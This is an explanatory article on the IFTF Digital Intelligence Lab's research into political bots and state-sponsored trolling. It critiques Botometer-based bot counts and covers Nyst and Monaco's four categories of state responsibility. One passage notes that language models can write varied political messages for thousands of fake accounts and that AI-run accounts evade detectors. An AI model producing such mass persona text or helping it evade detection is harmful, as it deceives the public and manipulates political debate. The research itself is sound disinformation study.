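# The Institute for the Future's Digital Intelligence Lab and its research on computational propaganda

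## The lab and its origins in the Oxford project

The Digital Intelligence Lab was a research group that studied political manipulation on social media. It belonged to the Institute for the Future, a non-profit forecasting organisation in Palo Alto, California, which grew out of the RAND Corporation in 1968. Samuel Woolley, a communication researcher, founded the lab in the autumn of 2017 and became its director. He came from the Computational Propaganda Project at the University of Oxford (the Oxford project). When the institute announced *The Human Consequences of Computational Propaganda*, a set of studies of the 2018 American midterm elections, it described the lab as "continuing Director Samuel Woolley's former work" at Oxford.

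The lab aimed to track how bots, false information and the manipulation of algorithms affect democracy, especially in the United States, and to share its findings with technology companies, policymakers and activists. The institute's *Digital Intelligence Lab Research Archive* also includes among the lab's guiding questions whether bots could support activists, journalists or teachers, and whether similar tools could give early warning of a harassment campaign. Most of the lab's publications dealt with harms rather than these beneficial uses.

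Computational propaganda is the use of algorithms and automation on social media to try to manipulate public opinion, whether or not the attempt succeeds. A political bot is an automated social media account used for political communication, often made to look like a person. Disinformation is deliberately false or misleading information. The terms overlap, but bots can also repeat true statements, and people can spread disinformation without automation.

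Suppose five people run 200 accounts each. One account announces that a candidate won last night's debate, and within minutes the other 999 repeat it. The candidate's hashtag climbs the list of trending topics. A reader, or a reporter on deadline, sees what looks like a thousand approving voters and cannot easily find out that only five people run the accounts. *Computational Propaganda in the United States of America* (Woolley and Guilbeault, 2017) compares the effect of one account to a splash and that of a thousand to a flood.

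They also describe a real case from April 2016, when Patrick Ruffini, a Republican strategist, published a spreadsheet of nearly 500 Twitter accounts that he believed were automated. Over a month these accounts had sent nearly two million tweets, or roughly 130 a day each, and about 400,000 of the tweets were about Donald Trump. Hundreds of accounts posted an identical message urging people who had received automated phone calls from Ted Cruz, Trump's rival for the nomination, to report Cruz to the federal communications regulator. Most of the accounts on Ruffini's list had no followers, so they can hardly have persuaded anyone directly. But they could raise the engagement counts on other people's posts, and they retweeted Trump's social media director nearly 15,000 times.

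### People and money

Woolley had co-founded the Oxford project and directed its research team, according to the biography by his publisher, Hachette Book Group. Philip Howard, an Oxford professor, held the European Research Council grant that supported the project from 2015 to 2020. Woolley moved to California gradually. The author note to the June 2017 paper already lists him as a fellow of the Institute for the Future, months before the lab existed, and the Oxford Internet Institute kept him on as an affiliated researcher while he ran the lab.

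Others also had ties to both the lab and the Oxford project. Nick Monaco, the lab's research director, was a research affiliate of the Oxford project and had worked on political manipulation at the network-analysis company Graphika and at Jigsaw, Google's think tank, according to NorCal WTC's *Nick Monaco*. Douglas Guilbeault, then a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania and an Oxford affiliate, is listed as a research fellow in the institute's *Affiliates*. Katie Joseff managed the lab's research. The lab named the Oxford project as a current collaborator.

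On 20 July 2018 the Hewlett Foundation awarded the lab a modest $150,000 for twelve months to study how AI, automation and algorithms spread disinformation and political polarisation in the United States. This is the lab's only grant whose amount is public. A New Venture Fund grant of unstated size paid for a survey of journalists and experts about false information. The Oxford work had drawn on larger and partly different sources. The European Research Council, the Ford Foundation and Jigsaw all supported the 2017 American study, so a company that owned a major social media platform, YouTube, helped pay for research on platform manipulation, though the study's data came from Twitter.

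### The 2017 study of the American election

Woolley and Guilbeault did long fieldwork among the people involved and statistically analyzed a large body of tweets, and the lab later adopted both methods.

The fieldwork ran from February 2016 until a few weeks after the presidential election that November. It included canvassing for Bernie Sanders in New York, calling and texting voters for Hillary Clinton in Detroit, and attending Trump rallies. Trump's headquarters turned the researchers away twice. They interviewed bot makers, digital strategists, security consultants, campaign staff and party officials, whose accounts often contradicted one another. Perhaps the most useful interview was with a Republican National Committee employee whom the paper calls Jane. She said that bots were a common and legal tactic in campaigns at every level, but she thought them a waste of money because "likes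 and retweets don't equal votes".

Woolley and Guilbeault drew two ideas from this material. First, bots "manufacture consensus" by making a candidate look widely supported, which may then attract real support. Second, bots "democratise" propaganda, because anyone with a little programming knowledge can run a network of accounts without belonging to a campaign. Woolley and Guilbeault suggest that bots built by ordinary citizens probably spread most of the propaganda in 2016, but this is a guess based on interviews, and the tweet data doesn't identify who owned the accounts.

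Woolley and Guilbeault replied that Jane's objection about votes set the wrong test. In their view, the first question is whether bots can influence the flow of political information, which may later affect many kinds of political behaviour. This is a sensible narrowing of the problem, but it sets an easier test to meet, and the results have to be read with that in mind.

For the statistical half, they collected about 17 million tweets from 1.8 million users between 1 and 11 November 2016, using hashtags connected with Trump, Clinton or the election in general. They then ran accounts through BotOrNot, the Indiana University tool later renamed Botometer, which uses machine learning to score how likely an account is to be automated. Any account scoring above 0.5 counted as a bot. They could classify only 157,504 users, about 9% of the total, and said this was because the other accounts were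 no longer available or not open to public access. Of the users they did classify, 15,805, or 10%, were counted as bots.

Both figures have known errors in opposite directions. Twitter deletes bots more often than people, so some of the busiest bots were probably gone before they could be scored. But BotOrNot tended to label organisations' accounts as bots; the paper's example is @BarackObama.

Next, Woolley and Guilbeault mapped who retweeted whom. They linked two accounts if each had retweeted the other, and kept the largest connected group, which contained 38,306 users and 3,517 suspected bots. To find its centre, they used k-core decomposition, which removes every account with fewer than a set number of links, say ten, and repeats this until every remaining account has at least ten links to the others. Nearly a third of the suspected bots remained at ten links or more. A second measure,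 betweenness centrality, counts how often an account lies on the shortest route between two others, which indicates how far it could act as a gatekeeper. On this measure, 204 bots scored above the average for all users.

Woolley and Guilbeault counted 15,904 humans who had retweeted at least one of 695 bots. The attention was very uneven. Only 122 of the bots had more than one human retweeter, and those 122 averaged 40 each. The paper's figures are not quite consistent, because the first two imply an average of at least 23 human retweeters per bot, but the paper gives an average of about two.

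A more serious problem is that the five most retweeted "bots" include @TeamTrump, the Trump campaign's official account. It is normal for thousands of supporters to retweet their candidate's campaign, and BotOrNot's known weakness with organisations would explain why the account was listed. The finding that humans spread bot content therefore rests partly on accounts that may not have been bots.

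The result that drew the most attention compares groups of suspected bots tweeting about the two candidates. Among accounts using Trump-related hashtags, the largest group of suspected bots that retweeted one another had 944 members, compared with 264 in the largest Clinton group. Woolley and Guilbeault then measured each group's transitivity, which is high when two accounts linked to the same third account also tend to be linked to each other. The Trump group scored 0.01, well above the average of 0.004 for a thousand random networks of the same size. The Clinton group scored 0.009, but more than half of its random counterparts scored higher. Woolley and Guilbeault concluded that the Clinton pattern might be an accident and that the Trump pattern showed signs of coordination.

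The difference in size is striking and consistent with earlier Oxford work, in which pro-Clinton bots were about a fifth as active as pro-Trump ones. The evidence for coordination is weaker. Human social networks nearly always cluster more than random ones because people with shared interests find each other, so a score above the random level can arise without a hidden organiser. The paper calls these groups "botnets", which suggests a common operator, but here the term means only that retweets linked the accounts. Using a Trump-related hashtag also does not prove that an account supported Trump.

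Woolley and Guilbeault acknowledged that they did not know who ran the bots, and named Russian hackers, rogue campaigners and everyday citizens as candidates. They left the effect on political behaviour to later studies, but closed by raising the possibility that bots had been "a key player" in tipping the election towards Trump through social media, which their network data could not show. Woolley later told PBS that the worry had been less about votes than about public opinion. The study measured neither votes nor public opinion, but it found that accounts resembling bots were numerous, well placed in the conversation, and more plentiful around Trump's hashtags than around Clinton's.

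### Counting countries and studying campaigns

The American paper was one of a series on individual countries, and a version of it became a chapter in Woolley and Howard's *Computational Propaganda* (2018), which Oxford University Press published a year after Woolley had started the lab. The book's nine country chapters cover Russia, Ukraine, Canada, Poland, Taiwan, Brazil, Germany, the United States and China. Monaco wrote the one on Taiwan. The countries range from established democracies to one-party states, and the chapters have different aims. Elizabeth Dubois and Fenwick McKelvey used the Canadian case to sort bots into types, while Dan Arnaudo traced the use of bots through pivotal events in Brazil. In a later review chapter, *Bots and Computational Propaganda*, Woolley summarized the book as arguing that political actors around the world often use bots during major events to spread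 and bolster false or misleading stories.

Meanwhile, the Oxford project had begun to count "cyber troops", its term for teams that a government, military or political party uses to manipulate public opinion on social media. The first inventory, *Troops, Trolls and Troublemakers* (2017) by Samantha Bradshaw and Howard, found them in 28 countries, with the earliest reports dating from 2010, and compared their messages, methods, budgets and staffing. The latest edition, which Bradshaw, Hannah Bailey and Howard published in January 2021 with data for 2020, found them in 81. Some of that rise must be due to better searching, because the inventories relied heavily on press reports and journalists were looking much harder for such teams in 2020 than in 2017.

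An inventory of this kind shows how widespread the practice is, but it reveals little about individual campaigns or the people they target. Most of the lab's work focused on those campaigns and people. The DISARM Framework, an outside directory of groups that work on disinformation, lists among the lab's publications a report on state-sponsored trolling, eight case studies from the 2018 midterms and three reports on how disinformation affects journalists. Woolley also worked on a study of antisemitic tweets before the midterms. However, a handful of cases picked because somebody had already noticed an attack cannot show how common such attacks are.

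### After Woolley

Woolley left for the University of Texas at Austin, where he became an assistant professor of journalism and led propaganda research at the Center for Media Engagement. He later moved to the University of Pittsburgh. For a time the institute still listed him as a research affiliate and the lab's founding director. He and Monaco went on to write a book, *Bots*, and Monaco later joined Microsoft as a cybercrime investigator.

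The institute put Jeff Yang, a former journalist and consumer-trends researcher, in charge of the lab. In *Meet Research Director Jeff Yang!*, an undated post on the institute's blog, Yang said that "digital intelligence" had so far meant mainly manipulation and "nefarious influence", while his own research had leaned towards online subcultures, fandom and social connection. The lab's work seems to have moved in that direction. Another undated page, for the institute's *Digital Influence Foresight Council Meet Up*, lists Yang as "Digital Intelligence Director" and co-host of a discussion group on how new technology shapes behaviour, with topics including shopping and virtual reality.

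The lab no longer operates in its original form. On its page for *Area of Concern*, part of the research on journalism, the institute attributes the work to "the former IFTF Digital Intelligence Lab". The institute does not appear to have announced the lab's closure or given a date for it. The institute has continued without the lab, and its executive director, Marina Gorbis, spoke on its behalf at Arizona State University in October 2025, according to ASU News' *Leading Futurist Discusses the Past, Present and Future of Futures* (2025).

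## Measuring how much of a campaign is automated

*Computational Propaganda, Jewish-Americans and the 2018 Midterms* was the lab's fullest attempt to measure how much of an online campaign was automated. Katie Joseff and Woolley wrote the study, which examined antisemitic tweets, for the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that fights antisemitism. The ADL released it on 26 October 2018, the day before a gunman killed 11 people at a Pittsburgh synagogue, and the press gave it a good deal of attention.

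Joseff and Woolley began by interviewing five Jewish Americans who worked in politics, journalism or public commentary. White supremacists or neo-Nazis had doxxed three of them, publishing private details such as a home address or phone number. Ellen, a former candidate, woke to thousands of messages, many threatening violence, after the founder of the white supremacist forum Stormfront told his supporters to attack her. Police patrolled the area around her house during the campaign. Zane, a journalist, found threats in the online guestbook for his wedding.

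The interviewees knew about bots but worried more about people. Mark, an economist, investigated the accounts attacking him and concluded that they were a "non-bot twitter mob", organised in groups but tweeting at human speed. Five interviews are too few to establish how common this is, and a target may mistake a bot for a person. That mistake was unlikely in the worst cases, though, because well-known extremists had started the attacks under their own names.

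### From 7.5 million tweets to 861 likely bots

For the statistical part, Joseff and Woolley collected 7,512,594 tweets between 31 August and 17 September 2018. Each contained at least one of 233 political hashtags, sorted into conservative, liberal, neutral and extremist groups. They searched the tweets for a list of terms connected with Jews or antisemitism and labelled each term by how hostile it was likely to be. They then ran accounts that had sent five or more tweets containing terms labelled "derogatory" or "lean derogatory" through Botometer, Indiana University's bot detector.

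Botometer returned scores for 3,060 of the 3,733 accounts. Joseff and Woolley counted any account scoring above 0.5 as a likely bot, which came to 861 accounts, or 28.14% of those scored. They concluded that people sent most of the abuse and that bots amplified it.

Some of the printed figures are wrong. The 2,199 likely humans make up 71.86% of the 3,060 scored accounts, but the study gives 67.45%, which would result from dividing by 3,260. It also puts the number of accounts without scores at 727 instead of 673, which would result from subtracting 3,006 rather than 3,060. Both errors look like mistypings of 3,060, and neither affects the main result. The missing accounts could affect it, since Joseff and Woolley suspected that Twitter had removed them. If all 673 were bots, the bots' share would rise to 41%, and if none were, it would fall to 23%.

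The study attributes 43% of tweets to bots, which is a more consequential figure. The 3,060 accounts sent 987,456 of the collected tweets, on any subject, and the likely bots sent 426,023 of those. But ADL's press release, *In Runup to the Midterms* (2018), presented the 43% as the bots' share of derogatory comments.

Another of the study's tables gives a better estimate. In it, 2.52% of the bots' tweets and 4.05% of the humans' tweets contain derogatory terms. That is about 10,700 tweets from bots and 22,700 from humans, so bots sent about 32% of the tweets containing derogatory terms. This figure is also unreliable, because the table repeats 2.52% for bots in three neighbouring columns, including the one for neutral terms, and repeats 4.05% for humans in the same columns. Somebody probably copied one column over the others, and it is impossible to tell which was the original.

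Others introduced more errors when they repeated the figures. The press release gives 80.26% as the share of "harassing tweets" that used right-wing hashtags, but in the study this is the conservative share of all tweets, hostile or not, under the ten most popular hashtags. The headline of WHYY's NPR story, *Nearly 30 percent of anti-Semitic online attacks are bots*, presented a share of accounts as a share of attacks, though the story gave the figure correctly.

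### What the word list caught

Another table appears to have its liberal and neutral rows swapped. According to the study's text, liberal hashtags made up 31% of the conversation and neutral ones under 10%, but the table reverses these figures. With the rows corrected, conservative hashtags appeared in less than twice as many tweets as liberal ones, rather than the six times as many reported in the study. The corrected table also shows derogatory terms in 2.02% of tweets with liberal hashtags, compared with 0.82% of those with conservative hashtags.

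The terms did not reliably pick out hostile tweets, which makes this result less startling. "Soap" was on the list because extremists use it to mock the Holocaust, but people using the hashtag #LiarInChief were mostly comparing Donald Trump's presidency to a soap opera. Under #Dems, the most common listed words were "Aryan" and "Nazi", and most of the accounts were using them to accuse Trump and other Republicans. An account could therefore enter the sample by making the soap-opera joke five times. "Aryan" could also bring an account in by itself, but "Nazi" could not, because Joseff and Woolley had labelled it as dependent on context.

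In the study's own counts, "soap" appears 4,656 times and the best-known English slur for Jews 168 times. The abbreviation "NWO", for the New World Order conspiracy theory, appears 27,318 times, which is roughly two in five uses of the terms that could bring an account into the sample. That theory has antisemitic roots, but not everyone who repeats it is attacking Jews. Joseff and Woolley reported several of these problems. Still, the 28% describes accounts that often used words on a list, including some accounts that were not hostile to Jews.

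### How Botometer scores an account

The lab had access to the third version of Botometer, launched in May 2018. *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2019) describes how it worked. It calculated 1,209 features from an account's profile, tweets and contacts, such as the timing of tweets, their emotional tone and whether the account's time zone matched that of its followers. It then passed these features to a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that each use a series of simple tests to classify the account as "bot" or "human". The developers had trained the trees on 57,155 accounts labelled as bots and 30,853 labelled as human.

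The raw score is the fraction of trees that vote "bot". Many users took a score of 0.3 to mean a 30% chance that the account was a bot, which is wrong. The developers therefore adjusted the bot score to behave more like a probability, and added a separate number, the complete automation probability (CAP), which also allows for how rare bots are. CAP comes from Bayes' theorem:

P(bot | score) = P(bot) × P(score | bot) / P(score)

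Here P(bot) is the share of all accounts that are bots, whatever their score. In *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017) estimated that 9–15% of active accounts were bots, and Botometer used the top of that range, 15%. Suppose a certain score is four times as common among bots as among humans. If half of all accounts were bots, an account with that score would have an 80% chance of being one. With bots at 15%, the chance falls to 41%, which is below a cutoff of 0.5.

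A CAP above 0.5 is a stricter test than a bot score above 0.5. Joseff and Woolley wrote that they used the "universal score" and described it as a language-independent CAP. But Botometer supplied a universal bot score and a universal CAP separately, so there is some doubt about which one they used.

The Oxford project had used a much simpler rule, which Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, call the 50-tweets-per-day criterion. Anyone can apply and check it, but it misses quiet bots and wrongly flags people who tweet all day. It can also disagree badly with Botometer. In the data the lab collected, the accounts that Botometer marked as bots averaged about 27 tweets a day, so on those tweets alone the Oxford rule would have classed the typical "bot" as human. Botometer could also wrongly give very high bot scores to accounts that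 hardly tweeted.

### Correcting the count for errors

A detector makes two kinds of mistake, and a raw count of bots contains both. The detection rate is the share of real bots that it catches, and the false positive rate is the share of humans that it wrongly labels as bots. The observed share of bots is then:

observed share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

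Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (observed share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

If Botometer caught 80% of bots and wrongly flagged 10% of humans, the lab's 28.14% would become (28.14 − 10) / (80 − 10), or 25.9%, because the missed bots would nearly offset the mislabelled humans. If it wrongly flagged 28.14% of humans, the lab could have got its result from a sample with no bots.

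Joseff and Woolley wrote that, according to earlier work, Botometer was more likely to miss bots than to mislabel humans, but they did not estimate either error rate for their sample. Even if Botometer missed a larger share of bots, it could still mislabel a greater number of humans when most accounts are human. In a group of 1,000 accounts with 150 bots, missing 40% of the bots would leave out 60 accounts, while wrongly flagging 10% of the 850 humans would add 85.

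### The dispute over false positives

Critics of Botometer have measured its errors by running it on accounts already known to be human or automated and by inspecting accounts it had flagged as bots.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, took the first approach. They scored 4,134 accounts every day for three months in 2019. The humans included members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and the bots were mostly accounts that openly described themselves as bots. They added a set of accounts that Botometer's developers had labelled and used for training, which should have been easy to classify.

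Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then weighted the sample so that 15% of it were bots, and applied a cutoff of 0.76 to the bot score. Keller and Klinger had used this cutoff, which is much stricter than the usual 0.5, in a 2019 study of German elections. Even so, 41% of the flagged accounts were human, and about 80% of the bots were missed. When German politicians were the only humans in the sample, 76% of the flagged accounts were human. Over the three months, 27% of the self-declared bots in the main list scored above the cutoff on some days and below it on others.

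Keller and Klinger reported that 9.9% of the followers of German parties were bots. Florian Gallwitz, a computer scientist, and Michael Kreil, a data journalist, repeated the analysis in May 2019 with the same cutoff and got 51.8%. They inspected by hand 109 flagged accounts, spread evenly through the list, and found no bots. More than a fifth of these accounts had tweeted only once, and many others had been inactive for months or years.

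They also obtained the list of 197,971 accounts that a study of vaccine tweets by Dunn and colleagues (2020) had classed as bots. Of the 121 accounts in their sample that still existed, 116 showed no automation, including those of a paediatrician in California and a former director at the World Health Organization. The other five were partly or wholly automated but harmless, such as a feed of Dutch research jobs.

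Gallwitz and Kreil also object on theoretical grounds that where the scores of humans and bots overlap, the number of bots a researcher finds depends largely on the choice of cutoff. Choosing a good cutoff requires knowing roughly how common bots are, which is what the researcher is trying to measure. The correction formula avoids this circularity only if the researcher has measured the error rates on similar accounts.

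The table applies the formula to the lab's 28.14% figure, using error rates that Gallwitz and Kreil report. The detection rates come from two lists of known bots, one from *New Scientist* (64% caught) and one from the website Botwiki (39.3% caught). The first row uses a study by Poddar and colleagues (2021), who checked 68 flagged accounts in a sample of 675 and found that 67 were human. This row is based on the assumption that the unchecked accounts were also human.

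| Human accounts | Wrongly flagged | True share of bots at 64% detection | True share of bots at 39.3% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users tweeting about Covid vaccines | 9.9% | 34% | 62% |
| Reuters journalists | 17.7% | 23% | 48% |
| UN Women staff | 21.9% | 15% | 36% |
| Staff of the German news agency dpa | 35.9% | below zero | below zero |

Most of these rates are for the bot score, and CAP should flag fewer humans but also catch fewer bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser did test CAP, at a cutoff of 0.25, and their results imply that it caught 29% of bots and wrongly flagged about 4% of humans. At those rates, about 97% of the lab's accounts would be bots, and the estimate would probably exceed 100% at the lab's stricter cutoff. Estimates above 100%, like the negative ones in the table, are impossible and mean that the error rates don't fit the accounts. Rates measured on politicians and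 journalists are of little use for judging people who tweet political slogans hundreds of times a fortnight.

### The replies

Botometer's developers objected that some of the German politicians in Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's sample might have used automation. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser went back to the 27 politicians whom Botometer had wrongly flagged as bots and found that one had used automation, by linking her Facebook page to Twitter so that her posts appeared on both. Most of the others had been inactive.

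On other points the developers largely agreed with their critics. In *Social Bots*, Yang, Varol and colleagues (2023) accept that Botometer loses accuracy on accounts unlike those in its training data. The fourth version, from 2020, has a separate classifier for each of several kinds of bot, which helps it with unfamiliar accounts. Yang, Varol and colleagues also warn against arbitrary cutoffs. For the most accurate results, they advise researchers to label some accounts from their own topic and train a detector on those. Otherwise, they suggest comparing the whole distribution of scores between two groups or repeating the analysis at several cutoffs. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had already rejected comparing distributions, because samples with the same share of bots can produce quite different distributions.

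Cresci, Yang and colleagues, who include two of Botometer's developers, were less conciliatory in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023, revised July 2025). They argue that Gallwitz and Kreil judged Botometer by the wrong definition. Botometer is designed to find accounts that are wholly or partly automated, but Gallwitz and Kreil looked for malicious programs that pretend to be people, and they counted accounts that automatically repost from other services as human. Cresci and colleagues add that public figures' accounts are a poor test of how Botometer treats ordinary users, because teams often run them. They also object to dismissing a whole field on the evidence of one tool. Platforms have removed accounts that bot researchers identified, and in other cases the platforms' own removals matched the researchers' findings.

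The point about definitions is fair, but it doesn't answer Gallwitz and Kreil's criticism of the studies they examined. In the vaccine sample, 116 of 121 labels are wrong even if every account with any automation counts as a bot. The objection to Gallwitz and Kreil's broader conclusion is stronger, since two samples from two studies cannot show that malicious bots are absent everywhere.

The lab's study falls somewhere between these positions. Its accounts had all tweeted at least five times in 18 days, and on average more than 300 times, so it avoided the dormant and single-tweet accounts that caused many of the errors among German party followers. In samples of people discussing a topic, Botometer wrongly flagged about 4% to 10% of humans, too few to explain the lab's 28%. But He and colleagues (2021) checked 500 accounts in the debate about masks and found no bots, though Botometer had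 flagged 29. Many of those 29 were just very active people, and the lab's sample was full of such people too.

Some of the 861 accounts probably used automation, but the true share could be well above or below 28%. Joseff and Woolley could have narrowed this range by inspecting 100 of the flagged accounts to estimate the share labeled correctly, to within about ten percentage points, and a similar number of unflagged accounts to look for missed bots. The study doesn't include such a check or a list of accounts that would let others do it. Its finding that most of the accounts were human is more reliable than the exact percentage, but it also depends on how many bots Botometer missed.

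### Language models and the loss of platform data

Some researchers had already begun to do more than score accounts one at a time. *Insights into elections*, a study of the same 2018 midterms, used three detectors together. One of them, DeBot, looks for accounts that tweet in synchrony. Such methods can expose a group whose members each look normal. They are also suited to finding out whether a campaign is organised, since people can coordinate without software, as Mark's attackers seem to have done.

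Language models have made the older approach even harder. In 2019, Gallwitz and Kreil argued in *The Social Bot Fairy Tale* that a program able to join a political discussion and pass for a person was implausible, because the chatbots of the day struggled even to make an appointment. That argument was reasonable then but no longer holds, since a language model can now write political arguments, answer replies and word the same message differently for each of a thousand accounts. Cresci and colleagues report that AI-run accounts evade current detection models. Botometer relied partly on patterns in wording and sentiment, and fluent, varied text removes many of those clues. The definition of a bot has also become less clear, because a person can have a model write a post and then publish it by hand from an account that isn't automated.

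Researchers have also lost much of the data they need to keep up. The lab collected tweets through Twitter's free data service, which the company, by then called X, closed to researchers in 2023. Reddit also restricted free access, and Meta announced it would shut CrowdTangle, the main tool for studying public posts on Facebook and Instagram. These restrictions make it hard to collect new examples of bots, train detectors on them and run those detectors at scale. Bot operators are much less affected because they can run accounts through ordinary phones instead of the official data service.

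The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give researchers access to data on reasonable request, and TikTok, Meta and Google have opened programmes for this. Cresci and colleagues found in 2025 that these programmes offered much less access than researchers had before and had strict, opaque application procedures. Newer networks such as Mastodon and Bluesky are more open, but they have fewer users, and researchers do not yet have reliable sets of known bots from them for testing detectors.

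## Deciding whether a state is behind a harassment campaign

Researchers use the term "attribution" for establishing who is responsible for a harassment campaign, which a count of bots cannot show. The lab addressed attribution in a July 2018 report, *State-Sponsored Trolling*, written by Carly Nyst and Nick Monaco and edited by Woolley. Nyst was a human rights lawyer and former legal director of the London charity Privacy International. *State-Sponsored Trolling* used its title phrase for a state's use of targeted online hate and harassment to intimidate and silence its critics.

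The work began before the lab existed, in a project directed by Camille François, a researcher on online manipulation. Its contributors came from the International Press Institute (IPI), a press freedom group in Vienna, and Global Voices, a citizen-journalism network. François and three colleagues developed the original method, and affiliates of the two organisations did much of the country research. Google's Jigsaw also wrote a detailed study of the subject but decided not to publish it, according to the website Boing Boing. Bloomberg used a leaked copy for an investigation published at the same time as the lab's report. Boing Boing read the investigation as implying that there was something improper about Jigsaw's decision.

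The research began in late 2015 and took more than eighteen months. Nyst and Monaco interviewed targets, reviewed earlier writing and analysed data when they could get it, which was not always possible because many of the attacks had happened before the research began. They describe more than fifteen cases in seven countries: Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Ecuador, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Venezuela. Several cases came from François's project, and Nyst and Monaco chose others partly for political comparison.

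### From blocking speech to drowning it out

Nyst and Monaco argue that in the early 2000s governments mostly tried to control information by making it scarce, as when India blocked Yahoo! Groups and China built its "Great Firewall". Over the following decade, they argue, states learned to produce information in bulk, and some began to flood their critics with abuse instead of blocking them. The columnist Bershidsky (2018), in *Politicised trolling is worse than fake news*, suggested that this might work because people can resist propaganda but nobody is immune to mass personal attacks.

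The report's own cases suggest that governments added the new method to the old ones. Turkey jailed more journalists than any other country in both 2016 and 2017. In the Philippines, the securities regulator revoked the licence of Rappler, a news site that trolls had been attacking for years. Nyst and Monaco acknowledge that blocking continues in many countries, so "shift" is probably too strong.

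"State-Sponsored Trolling" also lists signs that the attacks share. Trolls accuse the target of treason or spying. In Ecuador they called the journalist Martha Roldós a CIA agent, and in Azerbaijan they called the journalist Arzu Geybulla an Armenian spy. Women receive rape threats. Bots multiply the messages, and trolls take over the hashtags of events where the target is speaking, as they did to the Bahraini activist Maryam Al-Khawaja at the Oslo Freedom Forum. Some trolls report a target's real account as fake so that the platform suspends it. At the worst point, Rappler and its founder, Maria Ressa, received an average of ninety hate messages an hour.

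Another sign is that a leader's online campaign operation stays active after the election. Rodrigo Duterte assembled about 500 online volunteers for his 2016 presidential campaign in the Philippines and later gave key volunteers government jobs. He admitted paying trolls during the campaign but denied using them in office. Rappler found that many of the 26 troll accounts most important to the campaign stayed active during his presidency.

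Most of these signs are evidence of harassment but not of a state's involvement. The neo-Nazis who attacked Jewish Americans in the lab's midterm study also used threats and doxxing, and nobody suggested that a government had organised them. The election machinery is stronger evidence of a state's involvement because it connects the attackers to people who now hold power.

### Four kinds of state responsibility

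To decide whether a state is behind a harassment campaign, Nyst and Monaco borrowed an idea that Jason Healey of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, had applied to cyberattacks in 2012. Healey argued that policymakers should care less about who carried out an attack than about which state was to blame. Nyst and Monaco set out four ways a state can be to blame, which they say often overlap.

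A campaign is *state-executed* if it comes directly from the state or from people the state funds and directs. The researchers' examples include Ireli, a youth group that Azerbaijan's government helped found. Ireli wanted to train young people for "the information war" and was one of the main groups behind the first attacks on Geybulla.

In a *state-directed* campaign, the government gives instructions and others carry them out. Venezuela's communications ministry used Telegram channels to tell supporters which messages and hashtags to post. In one channel, it told them to attack Lorenzo Mendoza, the head of the country's largest private company, with a hashtag that blamed him for food shortages. Official accounts joined in, so the campaign was also partly state-executed.

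In a *state-incited* campaign, officials or their prominent allies point out a target and leave supporters to carry out the harassment. Diosdado Cabello, a former Venezuelan vice-president with a show on state television, encouraged viewers to attack Luis Florido. Florido, an opposition politician, had said that members of his party were being tortured in prisons under Cabello's control.

The last category, *state-leveraged*, covers attacks that appear independent but that a government then endorses or exploits. For example, Chinese officials cited online abuse of a French journalist as proof that she had hurt "the feelings of the Chinese people", and used the abuse to justify not renewing her visa.

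The categories are easier to define than to apply. Nyst and Monaco put Ireli under state execution, but in their chapter on Azerbaijan they write that bodies "at arm's length from the state" usually run the campaigns there, and they give the attacks on Geybulla as an example. They also write that Ireli received substantial government resources up to mid-2014. The attacks on Geybulla began that year and continued for years, so the evidence about funding covers only the start of the attacks.

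Some of the report's firmest technical evidence concerns hacking. Investigators traced denial-of-service attacks on Azerbaijani news sites to a government ministry, and phishing links sent to 120 accounts in Bahrain led back to the government. A state that hacks its critics is a plausible suspect when trolls attack them, but the hacking does not show that the state organised the trolls.

In early 2015 President Rafael Correa of Ecuador used his weekly television address to ask citizens to identify Crudo Ecuador, an anonymous satirist. An anonymous account then published the satirist's address, phone number and parents' names, along with password-protected documents that only his lawyer and the Ecuadorian Intellectual Property Institute, a state agency, were supposed to have. Correa's appeal makes the campaign at least state-incited. The documents suggest that someone with official access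 took part, although hackers had also targeted the satirist and could have stolen them.

None of the scheme's four categories is defined by a state's toleration of harassment alone, which leaves a gap for cases like one in Bahrain. During the 2011 uprising, a Twitter account called Hareghum published protesters' photographs, addresses and phone numbers and asked others to identify more of them. An official commission of inquiry found that the account had broken Bahraini and international law, but the government did nothing about it. This is good evidence that the state tolerated the account, but it does not show who ran it.

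### Three attacks in Turkey

The Turkish chapter has the most data. IPI studied three attacks on women journalists by interviewing people involved and mapping how the accounts interacted.

On 23 June 2013 Melih Gökçek, the mayor of Ankara and a member of the ruling AKP, posted 17 tweets attacking Selin Girit, who was covering the anti-government protests in Gezi Park for the BBC. He called her an English agent and asked everyone who loved their country to make his hashtags trend. Within hours, more than 35,000 tweets had used the main hashtag, and IPI found that Gökçek was the campaign's most influential user. The attack was plainly state-incited. It could also count as state-directed because the mayor told people what to post, although this does not show that the national government approved.

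On 28 April 2016 Ceyda Karan, who worked for the newspaper *Cumhuriyet*, tweeted about the two-year prison sentence she had just received over a column illustrated with images of the prophet Muhammad. Seventeen minutes later Fatih Tezcan, a pro-AKP television commentator with more than 400,000 followers, wrote that two years was "not enough". The abuse lasted nearly three days, and IPI collected 13,723 tweets from 5,800 accounts. Nyst and Monaco class the attack as state-incited, although no politician in office had called for it. That classification is right only if Tezcan was acting as a proxy for the government and not just as a supporter.

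Nevşin Mengü, a presenter at CNN Türk, covered the attempted coup of July 2016 and questioned the motives of some people who had come out on to the streets. Misleading clips and quotations soon circulated that made her look like a supporter of the coup, which could have led to serious charges. The campaign started with a tweet from a pro-AKP account with only 3,500 followers. Tezcan and Bayram Zilan, a newspaper editor who called himself an AKP journalist, then spread it, and the attack lasted about a week. Nyst and Monaco name no official who began the campaign, ordered it or made use of it afterwards. The campaign is state-incited if Tezcan and Zilan count as proxies, and otherwise it fits none of the categories.

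Nyst and Monaco see a progression in who led these attacks, from a mayor to a commentator to an obscure user. They call the third case the "final optimization" of Turkish state trolling because officials no longer had to start an attack themselves. The International Press Institute's *New reports highlight IPI research on state-sponsored trolling* attributes the start of the Mengü campaign to "government-linked accounts", but the lab's report describes the account that began it only as low-profile and pro-AKP.

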